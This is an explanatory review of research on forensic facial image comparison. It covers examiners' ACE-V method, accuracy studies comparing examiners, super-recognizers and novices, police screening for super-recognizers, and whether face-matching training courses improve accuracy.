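Facial examiners follow the same four steps as fingerprint examiners: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). *Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes how three border and immigration agencies applied these steps to the same test case. Before the first step, a case manager normally removes case details that might sway the examiner. One agency did not have the staff to do this, so one of its two examiners worked with the full case information.

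In the analysis, the examiner studies each image separately and decides whether it shows enough detail to compare. *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification* reports that the field has no minimum standard for image quality, so this decision depends on the examiner's judgment. *Prioritising quality* describes a six-point score meant to make the decision more consistent. The worst score was strongly associated with incorrect matches, and the two best scores with correct matches.

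Examiners use morphological analysis, which means comparing faces feature by feature with the help of a checklist. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group developed the checklist, and ASTM, a standards organization, publishes it. The list runs from the top of the face to the bottom and breaks each part into smaller ones. For an ear, the examiner notes the shape, relative size and position of the lobe and outer rim. Examiners also compare scars, marks and tattoos. OSAC advises against sorting features into types such as "Roman nose", because observers disagree about which type a feature belongs to.

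The examiner then weighs the similarities against the differences. OSAC defines this evaluation only as assessing the value of the details observed, and provides no formula. The method assumes that each face has a unique combination of features. Even if that is true, two people can look alike in the few features that a photograph shows clearly.

In the last step, a second examiner verifies the result. OSAC's definition allows the second examiner either to review the first examiner's opinion or to repeat the analysis independently. An independent analysis is the stronger check because knowing the first answer may incline someone to agree with it. The three agencies each had two examiners work independently. The supervisor in the Williams case did only a review.

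The checklist's accuracy depends heavily on the images. *Forensic Facial Comparison* (Bacci, Davimes and colleagues, 2021) summarizes tests in which analysts compared a target face with ten photographs of South African men. Accuracy was corrected for chance, so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It was 99.1% for sharp, informal photographs of the target, 97.3% for images from a digital security camera at eye level, and 82.6% for those from a digital camera mounted about three meters up. With an old analogue camera, it fell to 33.1%, and the analysts missed three quarters of the true matches.

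### Opinions in court

Examiners usually state how strongly the images support a conclusion. All three agencies in the exercise used a seven-point scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person), with 0 for inconclusive. All six examiners gave +2 to the same-person comparison and −2 to the different-person comparison. But +2 meant "moderate support" at two agencies and "strong support" at the third. Dutot and colleagues note that no standard scale exists, so a court cannot tell from the wording alone which of two experts is more certain.

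Countries differ in how examiners testify about whether two images show the same person. According to Bacci and colleagues, experts in Australia may only describe what they see, though their language can still be suggestive. Experts in England and Wales give a level of support, on a scale that requires a conclusion even when the images are poor. South African police experts can say that the images are impossible to analyze.

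Examiners were giving this testimony long before researchers had good evidence of its accuracy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Image Comparison and Interpretation Guidance Issue 2* says the field had been used in UK courts for more than 20 years but was poorly regulated and had no external accreditation. The three agencies in the 2026 exercise still had no accreditation for their face comparison methods.

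Examiners also used to measure faces in photographs, comparing distances and angles between landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. But the distances in a photograph also depend on the lens, the camera's distance and the angle of the head. A valid comparison needs matching conditions in both images, and security footage rarely provides them. OSAC cites research showing that the method gives inconsistent and possibly misleading results, and rules it out for every kind of facial comparison. An edition of the checklist, *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis*, also recommends against any use of the method.

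### Two seconds and thirty seconds

A few small studies had suggested that examiners outperform novices. White, Phillips and colleagues (2015) ran a larger test, reported in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*. They recruited 27 examiners at a May 2014 meeting of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group at the FBI Academy. The examiners had an average of seven years' experience, and about half had testified in court, according to the Royal Society's *Face identification by forensic experts* (2015). The comparison groups were 32 Australian students and 14 other people at the meeting, such as managers and technical experts, who did not regularly examine faces.

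On the short Glasgow test, the examiners got about 7% of pairs wrong, compared with about 19% for the general public.

The researchers also built a harder test from pairs that had caused errors for algorithms and for the best-performing students in earlier studies. It had 84 upright pairs and 84 upside-down pairs. Participants saw each pair for two seconds and then, about an hour later, for 30 seconds. Turning a face upside down disrupts the overall impression that people normally rely on, but leaves the separate features visible. Someone who compares features one at a time should therefore lose less accuracy.

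With upright and inverted pairs combined, examiners outperformed students at both durations, but they outperformed the other people at the meeting only at 30 seconds. Inversion also hurt examiners less than it hurt students. Both results fit a slow, feature-by-feature method, though the effect of inversion did not differ reliably between examiners and the others at the meeting.

The examiners scored higher on average, but not in every individual comparison. The researchers repeatedly drew one person at random from each group and compared their scores on upright pairs shown for 30 seconds. The examiner outscored the student in 82 of 100 draws, but the other attendee in only 62.

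Those attendees also beat the public's average on the Glasgow test, although they did not compare faces in their daily work. They may have tried harder than students do, or had a natural interest in faces. White and colleagues accept that motivation probably differed between the groups, but point out that passport officers and police also have reason to try hard and still match faces no better than students. Motivation also does not easily explain why the examiners outperformed the other attendees only when they had more time.

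### Three months for twenty pairs

Comparing faces in thirty seconds without tools is far from normal casework. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) therefore gave professionals three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of face images with their own tools and methods. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Participants rated each pair from −3 to +3.

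The researchers tested facial examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognizers. They included fingerprint examiners to see how forensic professionals without training in faces would perform. Students, who represented the general public, took the test in one sitting.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share above the 95th percentile of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
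| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

All three groups of face specialists did better than the fingerprint examiners and the students. The differences among the specialists were not statistically significant, but 13 super-recognizers are too few to rule out a real gap between 0.83 and 0.93.

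Being a forensic facial examiner does not guarantee high accuracy. At least one person in each specialist group scored below the median student, while at least one person in every group except the students scored a perfect 1.0. Nearly half of the examiners did not reach the level of the top 5% of students.

Some of this spread comes from the small number of pairs. AUC is based here on 96 comparisons, because each of the 12 same-person pairs is compared with each of the eight different-person pairs. An otherwise perfect examiner who rated one different-person pair above all the same-person pairs would lose 12 of those comparisons and drop to 0.875. One bad mistake could move someone from the top of the group to below its median. A test of 20 pairs can show that examiners as a group are good, but it is a weak basis for ranking them individually.

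The photographs were also better than many that reach examiners. They were taken with a six-megapixel camera from roughly the front, all within one academic year. The results therefore give little indication of how accurately examiners would identify a man in a baseball cap from a blurred still.

### Caution and agreement

A court needs to know how often an expert is confident and wrong. In the same test, examiners gave +3, the strongest "same person" rating, to 0.9% of the different-person pairs. With 57 examiners and eight such pairs, that is about four judgments. They gave −3, the strongest "different people" rating, to 1.8% of the same-person pairs. Super-recognizers made confident false identifications at a similar rate, but gave −3 to same-person pairs more often than examiners did.

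Hahn, Tang and colleagues reanalyzed these ratings in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022) to see how the two groups used the scale. Examiners used the whole scale, and their most common answers were +2 and −2. Super-recognizers most often chose +3 or −3 and avoided the midpoint. An investigator therefore learns less from a super-recognizer's +3 than from an examiner's.

Examiners also agreed with each other more than super-recognizers did. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, averaged 0.48 between pairs of examiners and 0.26 between pairs of super-recognizers. Part of this gap may reflect the examiners' higher median accuracy, since people who are right agree with each other. The rating scale may also have contributed, because the researchers designed it with help from forensic examiners, who were used to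 similar ones. A kappa of 0.48 is still only moderate agreement, so a second examiner will not always confirm the first one's opinion.

Within both groups, people who were more confident on average tended to be more accurate, but the link was modest for examiners (a rank correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.54 for super-recognizers). A confident manner is therefore a poor reason for a court to prefer one examiner to another.

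In 2018, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes ran a proficiency test with 20 pairs of face images, 13 of them showing the same person, and an 11-point response scale. Sixteen examiners averaged an AUC of 0.91 and 37 super-recognizers 0.88, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while novices averaged 0.76. Examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the test and super-recognizers 1.1 hours. Super-recognizers leaned strongly toward answering "same person" (c = −1.08), whereas examiners showed almost no bias (c = −0.10).

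Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 9.1% of the pairs and super-recognizers for 0.3%. Almost a third of the super-recognizers' errors were highly confident false identifications, and the examiners made none of these errors. But the 16 examiners each judged only seven different-person pairs, which gave 112 judgments where such an error was possible. Even if those judgments were independent, finding no such errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%.

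Super-recognizers and examiners also seem to gather information differently. When super-recognizers took the 2015 test of upright faces, they were highly accurate after two seconds, while examiners needed the longer viewing time to outperform students.

### Masked faces

A mask hides the nose and mouth and disrupts the overall impression of a face, but an examiner can still compare the eyes, brows and ears if both images show them. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification* (Noyes, Moreton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners keep their advantage when one face is masked. Sixty-one examiners and 39 professional teams had eight weeks to compare 20 pairs of images, each with one masked and one unmasked face. Half the pairs showed the same person. Eighty-four members of the public took the test online.

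| Group | Correct | Wrong | "No support" for either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Public | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% |

With "no support" answers excluded, examiners were right about 82% of the time, teams about 90% and the public about 60%, so the professionals' advantage did not come simply from declining to answer. But examiners leaned at least weakly toward "same person" on 15% of the pairs that showed different people.

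The choice of pairs may exaggerate the gap. The researchers picked the 20 pairs that members of the public had found hardest in a pilot study, where average accuracy was 51%. Such pairs are bound to be hard for untrained people, but may not be equally hard for someone who compares features separately. Individual results were also less impressive than the averages. Only 22 of the 61 examiners scored more than two standard deviations above the public's average, compared with 25 of the 39 teams.

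Teams made fewer errors than individual examiners, but Noyes and colleagues did not assign people to teams at random. Each agency followed its usual practice, so the agencies that use teams may have had better staff. The researchers also did not know whether team members discussed each pair, combined separate judgments or divided up the work. In the 2018 European test, laboratories that submitted group answers also scored higher than individual examiners, with an average AUC of 0.97.

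### Training or selection

The examiners in these studies were volunteers, and many came from the organizations that write the profession's guidelines. The examiners White tested were attending a working group meeting, Phillips's team recruited examiners through emails to that working group and an OSAC subcommittee, and the examiners in the mask study belonged to the European network. Most of them probably knew they were taking a test. Examiners in a small police unit with no such connections could well do worse, and these studies cannot show by how much.

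It is also unclear how much of the examiners' skill comes from their training. Laboratories may hire people who are already good with faces, and trainees who struggle may leave. Either would make examiners look better than the public even if the training had no effect. The super-recognizers in Phillips's study did well without forensic training, which shows that natural ability can contribute a lot to accuracy.

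*Jack of all trades, master of one* describes tests of 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners. Each group did best in its own specialty but also beat novices in the others. A general eye for detail or a willingness to work carefully therefore explains some of the face examiners' advantage, but not all of it, because fingerprint and firearms examiners did not match faces as well. The rest could come from training and practice with faces or from hiring people who were already good at recognizing them.

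Training may explain more of the examiners' caution than of their accuracy. Police work alone does not seem to produce that caution, since the police super-recognizers in the 2018 European test leaned toward "same person" even more than the civilian ones did. Hahn and colleagues suggest testing whether super-recognizers use the scale differently after forensic training. If they do not, examiners may have been cautious before their training.

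## Super-recognizers in police work

Several police forces now look for staff who are naturally good with faces instead of trying to train everyone. The idea began when Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama tested four people who believed they had this ability and called them "super-recognizers" (*Super-recognizers*, 2009). According to *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021), the four said they could recognize near-strangers after many years and sometimes hid this ability to avoid alarming people.

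Lander and colleagues report that the four super-recognizers Russell's team studied all outscored each of 25 ordinary participants on two tests. One used photographs of celebrities from before they were famous, and the other required people to learn new faces. Russell's team concluded that the four were about as far above average at recognizing faces as people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognizing faces, are below it. In Harvard's *super recognizers never forget a face* (2009), Russell described face recognition as a spectrum of ability. If so, super-recognizers are the people at the top of that spectrum, and researchers have to choose where the group begins.

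Face recognition ability is partly inherited. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, cite three twin studies that found a substantial genetic contribution to face recognition scores. Such studies test whether identical twins, who share all their genes, have more similar scores than fraternal twins, who share about half. Much of this evidence comes from tests of face memory, so it is less informative about comparing two photographs side by side. The evidence also does not rule out improvement through training.

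### The screening tests

The most common screening test is the extended Cambridge Face Memory Test, or CFMT+. People study six men's faces and then pick them out from sets of three, over 102 trials. The trials get harder as the view and lighting change and visual noise obscures the pictures. Someone who guessed would score about 34.

The short Glasgow test is too easy to separate the best performers from very good ones. Researchers often define a super-recognizer as someone who scores at least two standard deviations above average. The published average for this test is 81.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so meeting that definition would require a score of 100.7%.

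The UNSW Face Test combines a memory task with a sorting task. The average score is 58.9%, which leaves room to distinguish between strong performers. But scores are less stable from one sitting to the next, with Bate and colleagues reporting a correlation of 0.59 between two sittings. They also report a correlation of only 0.31 between this test and the CFMT+.

### Why retest scores fall

Any test score reflects some luck as well as ability. Far more people have an ability just below a high cut-off than above it, so many of those who pass do so because they were lucky.

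Suppose that 1,000 officers take the UNSW test, and that their scores follow a bell curve with the published average of 58.9% and standard deviation of 5.8 points. A police force selects everyone more than 1.7 standard deviations above average, which means a score above about 68.8%. About 45 officers pass, with an average score of 71.1%. If they take the test again and do not benefit from practice, their expected average is:

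average + correlation × (first score − average)  
= 58.9 + 0.59 × (71.1 − 58.9)  
≈ 66.1%

The group loses five points although nobody's ability has changed, and only about 13 of the 45 would pass a second time. The group is still well above average, so the selection worked, but most of its members are less exceptional than their first score suggested. A force can reduce this problem by using several tests, because few people are lucky on all of them.

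### Police teams in London and elsewhere

London's Metropolitan Police was the first force to build such a team. It recruited officers who were particularly interested in face recognition and did well on an undisclosed memory test. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four of these officers in their office. The Models Face Matching Test uses photographs of male models whose hair, clothes and lighting vary between shoots. The third test used coarse images of celebrities and their lookalikes, and its scores below cover only celebrities the viewer knew well.

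| Test | Four officers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Short Glasgow test | 95.8% | 81.3% (194 police trainees) |
| Models Face Matching Test | 90.3% | 73.6% (54 students) |
| Celebrities and lookalikes | 93% | 73% (30 students) |

The four officers did well on all three tests, but they were too few to show how good the whole team was. They also had a professional reputation to protect, while the students in the celebrity test took part for course credit. Dunn and colleagues report that ten London officers studied by Davis and colleagues outscored ordinary participants by a smaller average margin, about 10 percentage points.

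Police in Cologne, Berlin and Queensland have also used super-recognizers or selected staff with face tests. *Super‐recognizers* (Ramon, Bobak and White, 2019) lists well-known cases in which super-recognizers reportedly helped, including the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury and the mass assaults on women in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. Berlin's super-recognizers worked on the European Football Championship and on investigations into New Year's riots, according to *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026).

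Such cases are weak evidence because they don't show how often the same officers named the wrong person, or how well their colleagues would have done. Ramon and colleagues point out that the studies available in 2019 had found super-recognizers ahead of other people by 5 to 17 percentage points. One commercial agency claimed a much larger gap, saying that super-recognizers remember 80% of the faces they have seen and other people about 20%.

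### Screening the New South Wales police

Dunn and colleagues describe in much more detail how a large force can select super-recognizers. They invited about 17,000 staff of the New South Wales Police Force to take the CFMT+, the short Glasgow test and the UNSW test online. About 1,650 completed all three. Their average scores were close to the published norms on the CFMT+ and the UNSW test, and about eight points above the norm on the Glasgow test.

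The researchers compared two selection rules. The strict rule required a score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the published average on each of three tests. On the Glasgow test only a perfect score qualified, since 39 out of 40 is 1.67 standard deviations above average. Fifteen people, about one in 110, passed. The lenient rule applied the same cut-off to a person's average across the three tests, and 54 people passed, including those 15. Thirty-eight of the 54 came to the laboratory for further tests, including 11 who had met the strict rule.

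One test used candidate lists of eight faces, like those that passport staff check for fraud, and half the lists contained the right person. All 38 officers averaged 65.4%, and the 11 who had met the strict rule averaged 73.4%. The full group outscored students by 1.49 standard deviations, or roughly 20 percentage points if the students' scores varied as much as the officers'.

Neither average differed significantly from the facial examiners' average. But the reported statistics imply that no more than seven examiners took this test, too few to show that the groups are equally good. Even the officers selected by the strict rule got more than a quarter of the lists wrong.

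Another test used the 53 pairs of selfies and passport photographs that were hardest for algorithms to classify. The full group scored 0.80 and the strict group 0.82; guessing would score 0.5. Both groups did far better than students. Examiners significantly outscored the full group but not the strict group. The test is relevant to human review because reviewers are most useful on pairs that the software is likely to get wrong.

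The laboratory tests also showed that some officers had scored well by luck. Twelve of the 38 fell below the 1.7 cut-off on both memory and matching. Ten passed on both, 14 on matching only and two on memory only. All but two of the 38 still scored above the student average overall, and everyone who had met the strict rule was clearly above it. The strict rule is therefore good at screening out lucky scorers, but an agency with 100 staff might find only one person who meets it, or none.

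### What a screening score predicts

The New South Wales study compared selection rules but did not establish which of the three tests best predicts police work. In research by Balsdon and colleagues, cited by Ramon and colleagues, scores on a task like the passport one correlated at 0.41 with a short form of the Cambridge memory test and at 0.46 with the Glasgow test. Another study found a correlation of only 0.18 for spotting a person in a crowd.

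Ramon and colleagues simulated how much screening tests with such correlations could improve accuracy. They assumed that unselected staff were right 75% of the time and that the test had a correlation of 0.5 with the job. Selecting people who scored more than one standard deviation above average raised accuracy to about 83%, and selecting those more than two above raised it to about 87%. The gain is proportional to the correlation, so at 0.18 the stricter cut-off would add only about four percentage points.

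Selection gives an agency this improvement without training anyone. It still leaves many errors, though, and the improvement depends on choosing a test that resembles the job.

### Real police images in Berlin

Ramon and Vowels tested whether laboratory scores predict performance on authentic police material. The Berlin Police invited all of its nearly 18,000 officers to take part, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five tests made from police images. The wrong answers in the police-image tests were faces that an open-source algorithm had mistakenly matched to the target, so to do well, an officer had to avoid the algorithm's mistakes, as a reviewer of search results must.

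Sixty-eight of the 270 met the laboratory criteria for super-recognizers. On average, they outscored the others on all five police tests, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recognizer would beat a randomly chosen colleague from the other group about 62% of the time on the test with the smallest gap and about 83% on the test with the largest. Some officers who had not met the laboratory criteria were among the best on the police images.

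The study may understate the super-recognizers' lead over typical officers, because volunteers who did poorly on all three laboratory tests did not take the police tests. But Ramon helped develop the Berlin test and advises the force, so a study by researchers with no stake in the test would be stronger evidence.

### Disagreement over who counts

Researchers do not agree on who is a super-recognizer. Bate and colleagues reviewed 25 papers and set aside four with special entry rules. Twelve of the other 21 had relied on a single test, nine on the CFMT+ and three on the Glasgow test. According to Ramon and Vowels, Phillips's team accepted people who had scored above average on any test in the super-recognizer literature. That loose rule may help explain why the team's 13 super-recognizers varied so much.

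Cut-offs vary too. On the CFMT+, the Berlin researchers required 85 out of 102. Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks and fake masks*, required 95, along with a perfect Glasgow score and at least 33 out of 40 on the Kent test. The Berlin criteria also allow someone to qualify with high scores on only two of three tests. Nador, Uittenhove and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Recognizers, or Su-Perceivers?*, list the scores of seven Berlin super-recognizers. Two of them got 73 and 82 on the CFMT+, within the range of 58 to 83 that Ritchie's team treated as typical.

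Critics also object to using a memory test to choose people for matching work, which does not rely on memory, but people with exceptional face memory are usually also better at matching. In *Solving the Border Control Problem*, Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016) found that seven such people outperformed ordinary participants on two matching tests that resembled border checks.

The link is much weaker for individuals. Among the 38 New South Wales officers, memory and matching scores had a rank correlation of only 0.42. The correlation would probably be higher in an unselected group, since all 38 had already scored highly. But an agency that uses only a memory test to choose staff for matching work will probably miss some of its best matchers.

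### How super-recognizers look at faces

Recent research suggests that part of super-recognizers' advantage comes from where they look. Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, used eye-tracking data from 37 super-recognizers and 68 typical viewers. Participants had five seconds to learn each face, and in most trials they saw it through a window that followed their gaze and revealed as little as 12% of the face at a time.

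The researchers reconstructed what had reached each viewer's retina, sharp where the person looked and blurred elsewhere. They gave these images to nine neural networks trained to recognize faces. The networks matched faces more accurately from what super-recognizers had seen than from what other viewers had seen. Super-recognizers look at more of the face, but a small advantage remained after the researchers accounted for the amount of information, so super-recognizers also seem to choose more informative parts. Those parts differ from face to face, so the finding does not yield a simple rule such as "look at the eyes." The participants were learning faces, and people may look at faces differently when comparing two photographs.

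The advantage may not be specific to faces. Nador and colleagues recorded brain activity in the seven Berlin officers and eight other people and found no face-specific response that separated the groups, though fifteen people are too few to rule one out. The New South Wales officers also beat students at remembering and matching pictures of houses, by 81% to 68%, which suggests that part of their skill is a general ability to notice visual detail.

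### Identifications in court

Robertson and colleagues note that London's super-recognizers give evidence in court, although other people can hardly confirm their identifications. Ramon and colleagues cite reports that super-recognizers in the United Kingdom have testified as ordinary police witnesses, but say they know of none who has testified as an expert. A facial examiner can explain to a court which features led to a conclusion, but a super-recognizer who simply recognizes a face may have no such reasoning to offer. The court then has to rely on the witness's record and test scores, which is difficult because the Metropolitan Police is secretive about its selection test.

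A super-recognizer's confidence is a poor substitute for reasons, since super-recognizers made more highly confident false identifications than examiners did in the 2018 European test. An officer can also recognize a face correctly but be wrong about where they saw it. In one of the New South Wales tests, people studied faces set against background scenes. Super-recognizers later recognized 64% of the faces, compared with 50% for students. But when asked whether a face they recognized had appeared against the same scene before, both groups were right only about 63% of the time. If an officer links a man on security video to an earlier crime, a court therefore needs separate evidence that the officer saw him in connection with that crime rather than in, say, a local coffee shop.

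## What training courses do and do not improve

Agencies that cannot choose their staff by ability usually try to train them. Towler and colleagues describe training courses as by far the most common way to try to prevent face-matching errors. Many employers treat attendance at a course as evidence of competence, and courts have accepted it as evidence of expertise.

### What the courses teach

Towler and colleagues reviewed the materials of eleven training courses. Nine came from police, passport, border, immigration and security agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US, and two came from a private biometrics company. Most took place in person and lasted one day.

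All eleven courses cover facial anatomy and tell trainees to compare faces part by part. Many also have trainees sort features into categories, such as round, square or diamond-shaped faces, and treat matching categories as evidence of a match. OSAC advises against this, and the same research group had already found that training in face shapes did not improve accuracy.

Most courses also explain how a camera changes a face's appearance. The nose, for example, looks larger relative to the ears in a close-up than in a photograph taken from farther away. Some courses describe the effects of aging in detail, including drooping earlobes, sagging jawlines and receding hair.

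Trainees on every course do practical exercises and learn whether their answers were right. But fewer than half the courses mention that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two cite research on error rates. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group's international guidelines for such courses cite no research showing that the recommended content works.

### Accuracy before and after a course

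The researchers then tested four of the courses, labeled A to D. Participants took face-matching tests before and after the course, with different pairs of equal difficulty each time. Control groups took the same tests but received unrelated training or, for Course D, face training that had already proved ineffective. This let the researchers separate the effect of a course from the effect of repeating a test.

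| Course | Length | People trained | Control group | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, online | 1 hour each | 60 students | 30 students | None on any of three tests |
| C, in person | Half a day | 204 government staff | 42 people recruited online | None on any of three tests |
| D, in person | 3 days | 32 police officers and civilian staff | 20 students | On two of three accuracy tests |

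There is strong evidence that the short courses did not improve accuracy. The results for Courses A and B were 33 to 111 times more likely if the courses had no effect than if they improved accuracy. For Course C, the figure was 5 to 14 times. About half of Course C's trainees had taken an earlier course and may already have gained any benefit from training, but the 99 first-time trainees did not improve either.

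Even so, 93% of Course C's trainees believed they had become more accurate, compared with 31% of the control group. An agency therefore cannot judge a course by asking the people who took it. A course that raises confidence but not accuracy could do harm if it makes reviewers less willing to doubt a match.

Course D introduced police staff to the feature-by-feature method that facial examiners use. Its trainees improved on the Glasgow test, reaching 93%, and on a test that mixed upright and upside-down faces. They did not improve on the test most like their work, which paired mugshots and similar photographs with poorer images, some taken years apart. After three days of training they scored 72% on it, compared with 71% for the untrained students. Poor images may not show enough detail for the method to help.

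The trainees also lacked two signs of an examiner's expertise. When they rated how similar individual features were, their ratings predicted the right answer no better than the students' did, and turning faces upside down reduced both groups' performance equally. But the researchers tested only 32 trainees, and they tested them the day after the course ended, so they could not have detected a skill that develops with later practice.

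The only earlier published evaluation that Towler and colleagues found dates from the 1970s. It tested a three-day course that taught police officers to exaggerate distinctive features in their minds and put names to them. The officers did no better afterwards than an untrained group.

### Teaching people which features to compare

Courses may fail because they tell trainees to compare every feature without telling them which ones are most useful. Towler, White and Kemp (2017) found that untrained people matched faces more accurately when they first rated how similar 11 features were in each pair. Megreya and Bindemann (2018) report in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* that this gain came from same-person pairs and did not carry over to a second set of photographs.

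Examiners' ratings of the ears and of facial marks, such as scars, moles and freckles, were the best guide to whether two photographs showed the same person. Novices said they relied more on the eyes and face shape.

In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) turned this finding into slides that took about six minutes to read. They told readers to avoid looking at the face as a whole, ranked the features by usefulness, and explained how to compare ears and marks. Another group saw the ranking reversed, with the mouth and face shape at the top. A control group read about resolving conflicts.

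In the first experiment, 60 students judged difficult pairs of faces. AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 among those who learned about ears and marks, but did not reliably change in the other two groups. The researchers then tested 121 people online with different sets of photographs. On the Glasgow test, people who learned about ears and marks improved from 81% to 86%, a gain of about five percentage points, which the researchers report as 6% relative to the starting score. The scores of those who saw the reversed ranking fell from 81% to 74%, yet 86% of them believed the training had helped.

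In this second experiment, participants became better at rejecting pairs that showed different people, but not at accepting true matches. Police reviewers need to be good at rejecting false matches because search software selects lookalikes. When one photograph in each pair was of low quality, participants still became better at rejecting different-person pairs, but the training did not reliably raise overall accuracy. The training could have done little to help a reviewer judge an image as coarse as the one in the Williams case.

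The photographs in each pair were also taken on the same day or within months of each other. Over the life of a passport, blemishes heal and new marks appear, so a reviewer who relies on marks could reject a genuine traveler. Because participants judged single pairs without similarity scores, the results do not show how much the training would help someone working through a candidate list.

Ears and the upper face often stay visible when someone wears a mask, so Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) tested the same diagnostic feature slides on pairs of faces in which one wore a digitally added mask. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, 46 people saw these slides and a control group of 44 saw the conflict-resolution slides. The trained group's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.8%, while the control group's stayed at about 72%. But on AUC, the main measure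 chosen in advance, the trained group's gain was not reliably larger than the control group's.

However, Megreya and Bindemann found that telling people to compare ears can make them less accurate. They gave students in Qatar a one-line instruction to concentrate on a single feature. On Arab faces, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.9% among students told to compare eyebrows, and fell from 82.8% to 74.8% among those told to compare ears. Concentrating on the eyes made no reliable difference. None of the three instructions helped with Caucasian faces.

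The researchers' cropping of the photographs may have altered the outline of the ears, which could explain the conflict. The most useful feature may also vary between groups of faces, or from one person to the next. Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce the effects of these one-line instructions in an online test with other photographs. The evidence for ears and marks is stronger because it comes from several sets of images, but an agency should test the training on its own photographs before adopting it.

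### Feedback after every pair

Staff rarely learn whether their decisions at work were right, but in a training exercise they can find out immediately. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, gave 84 students the 40 pairs of the short Glasgow test and told half the students after each answer whether it was correct. Accuracy in that group rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight, while the other students stayed at about 85%.

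To test whether the benefit carried over to new faces, the researchers screened 1,440 students and selected 56 good and 56 poor face matchers. All of them judged 168 pairs, but only half of the students received feedback. They then took a test made of varied internet photographs of strangers. Feedback made no difference to the good matchers, but the poor matchers who had received it had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.45 on the new photographs, compared with 1.16 for the poor matchers who had not.

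In the first experiment of *The effect of feedback on face matching accuracy* (Alenezi and Bindemann, 2013), 50 students worked through seven blocks of 40 face pairs, and half of them received feedback during three of the blocks. Feedback did not raise accuracy above its starting level of about 90%. But students who never received it became steadily worse at rejecting different-person pairs, while the others stayed as accurate on such pairs, even with new faces after the feedback had stopped.

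The two sets of findings may be compatible. White's team did not test anyone on the internet photographs before training, so poor matchers without feedback may have scored lower because their accuracy fell over 168 pairs, rather than because feedback taught the others something new. A decline without feedback would not explain the rise from 82% to 92% in White's first experiment, so feedback probably can teach weak matchers a little. Even if it only prevented a decline, it would be useful for staff who review faces all day.

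White's team suggests adding short feedback sessions to the working day, much as airports already do for baggage screeners. An agency could use pairs of photos from its own files if it knows for certain who is in them.

### Learning from a better partner

People can also learn by working with someone who is better at the task. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students match faces alone, then with a partner, then alone again. In two experiments, the partner with the lower initial score did better in the final round than in the first, while the stronger partner's score did not change.

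Bad luck in the first round could explain part of such a gain. Dowsett and Burton checked this by having 18 people complete all three rounds alone. The weaker half of that group did not improve, which suggests that the partner mattered, though the check was small.

In *The pairs training effect in unfamiliar face matching* (2022), Ritchie, Flack and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 pairs of friends and added a test about three weeks later. The 16 weaker partners who completed every round scored 65% alone, 84% with their partner, 77% alone immediately afterwards and 74% in the later test.

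Pair work is the only one of these methods whose effect the researchers measured weeks later; the studies of feature training and feedback tested people only in the session in which they learned. But the delayed test reused the photographs from the first round, so it does not show that the weaker partners would have kept their advantage on new faces. They did improve on new faces when tested immediately after the pair work. A control group that saw the same photographs in the same order, but always worked alone, did not improve when they saw the first set again, so familiarity with the pictures is unlikely to explain the result.

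Nobody has established what the weaker partners learn. Ritchie and colleagues found that stronger partners were no more confident than weaker ones, and no faster or slower, and that what the pairs discussed did not explain the gain. An agency could still use the method cheaply by testing its staff and pairing weak matchers with strong ones for part of a training day.

### How examiners might acquire their skill

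Facial examiners clearly outperform the public, yet training courses barely improve anyone's accuracy. These findings can both be true if examiners' skill doesn't come from courses. UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) reports that examiners learn their method on the job over several months or even years, while most other people who compare faces for a living take much shorter courses.

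Recruiting people who are already good with faces could explain the puzzle without any learning, but it does not readily explain why examiners behave somewhat differently from super-recognizers, people with exceptional natural ability. In UNSW's *study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015), the psychologist David White says that super-recognizers seem to judge a face automatically and as a whole, whereas examiners analyze it. Laboratories may also attract people who naturally attend to detail, which could account for this difference.

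The examiners' slow method probably accounts for some of their skill. In the 2017 feature-rating study, examiners scored 89% and novices 78%, a relative advantage of 14%. Six minutes of instruction about ears and marks gave novices a relative gain of 6%, so Towler and colleagues conclude that knowing where to look explains roughly half of the examiners' advantage. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people and different tests. Careful work alone does not explain the facial examiners' skill, since fingerprint examiners also work carefully but did much worse in the three-month test.

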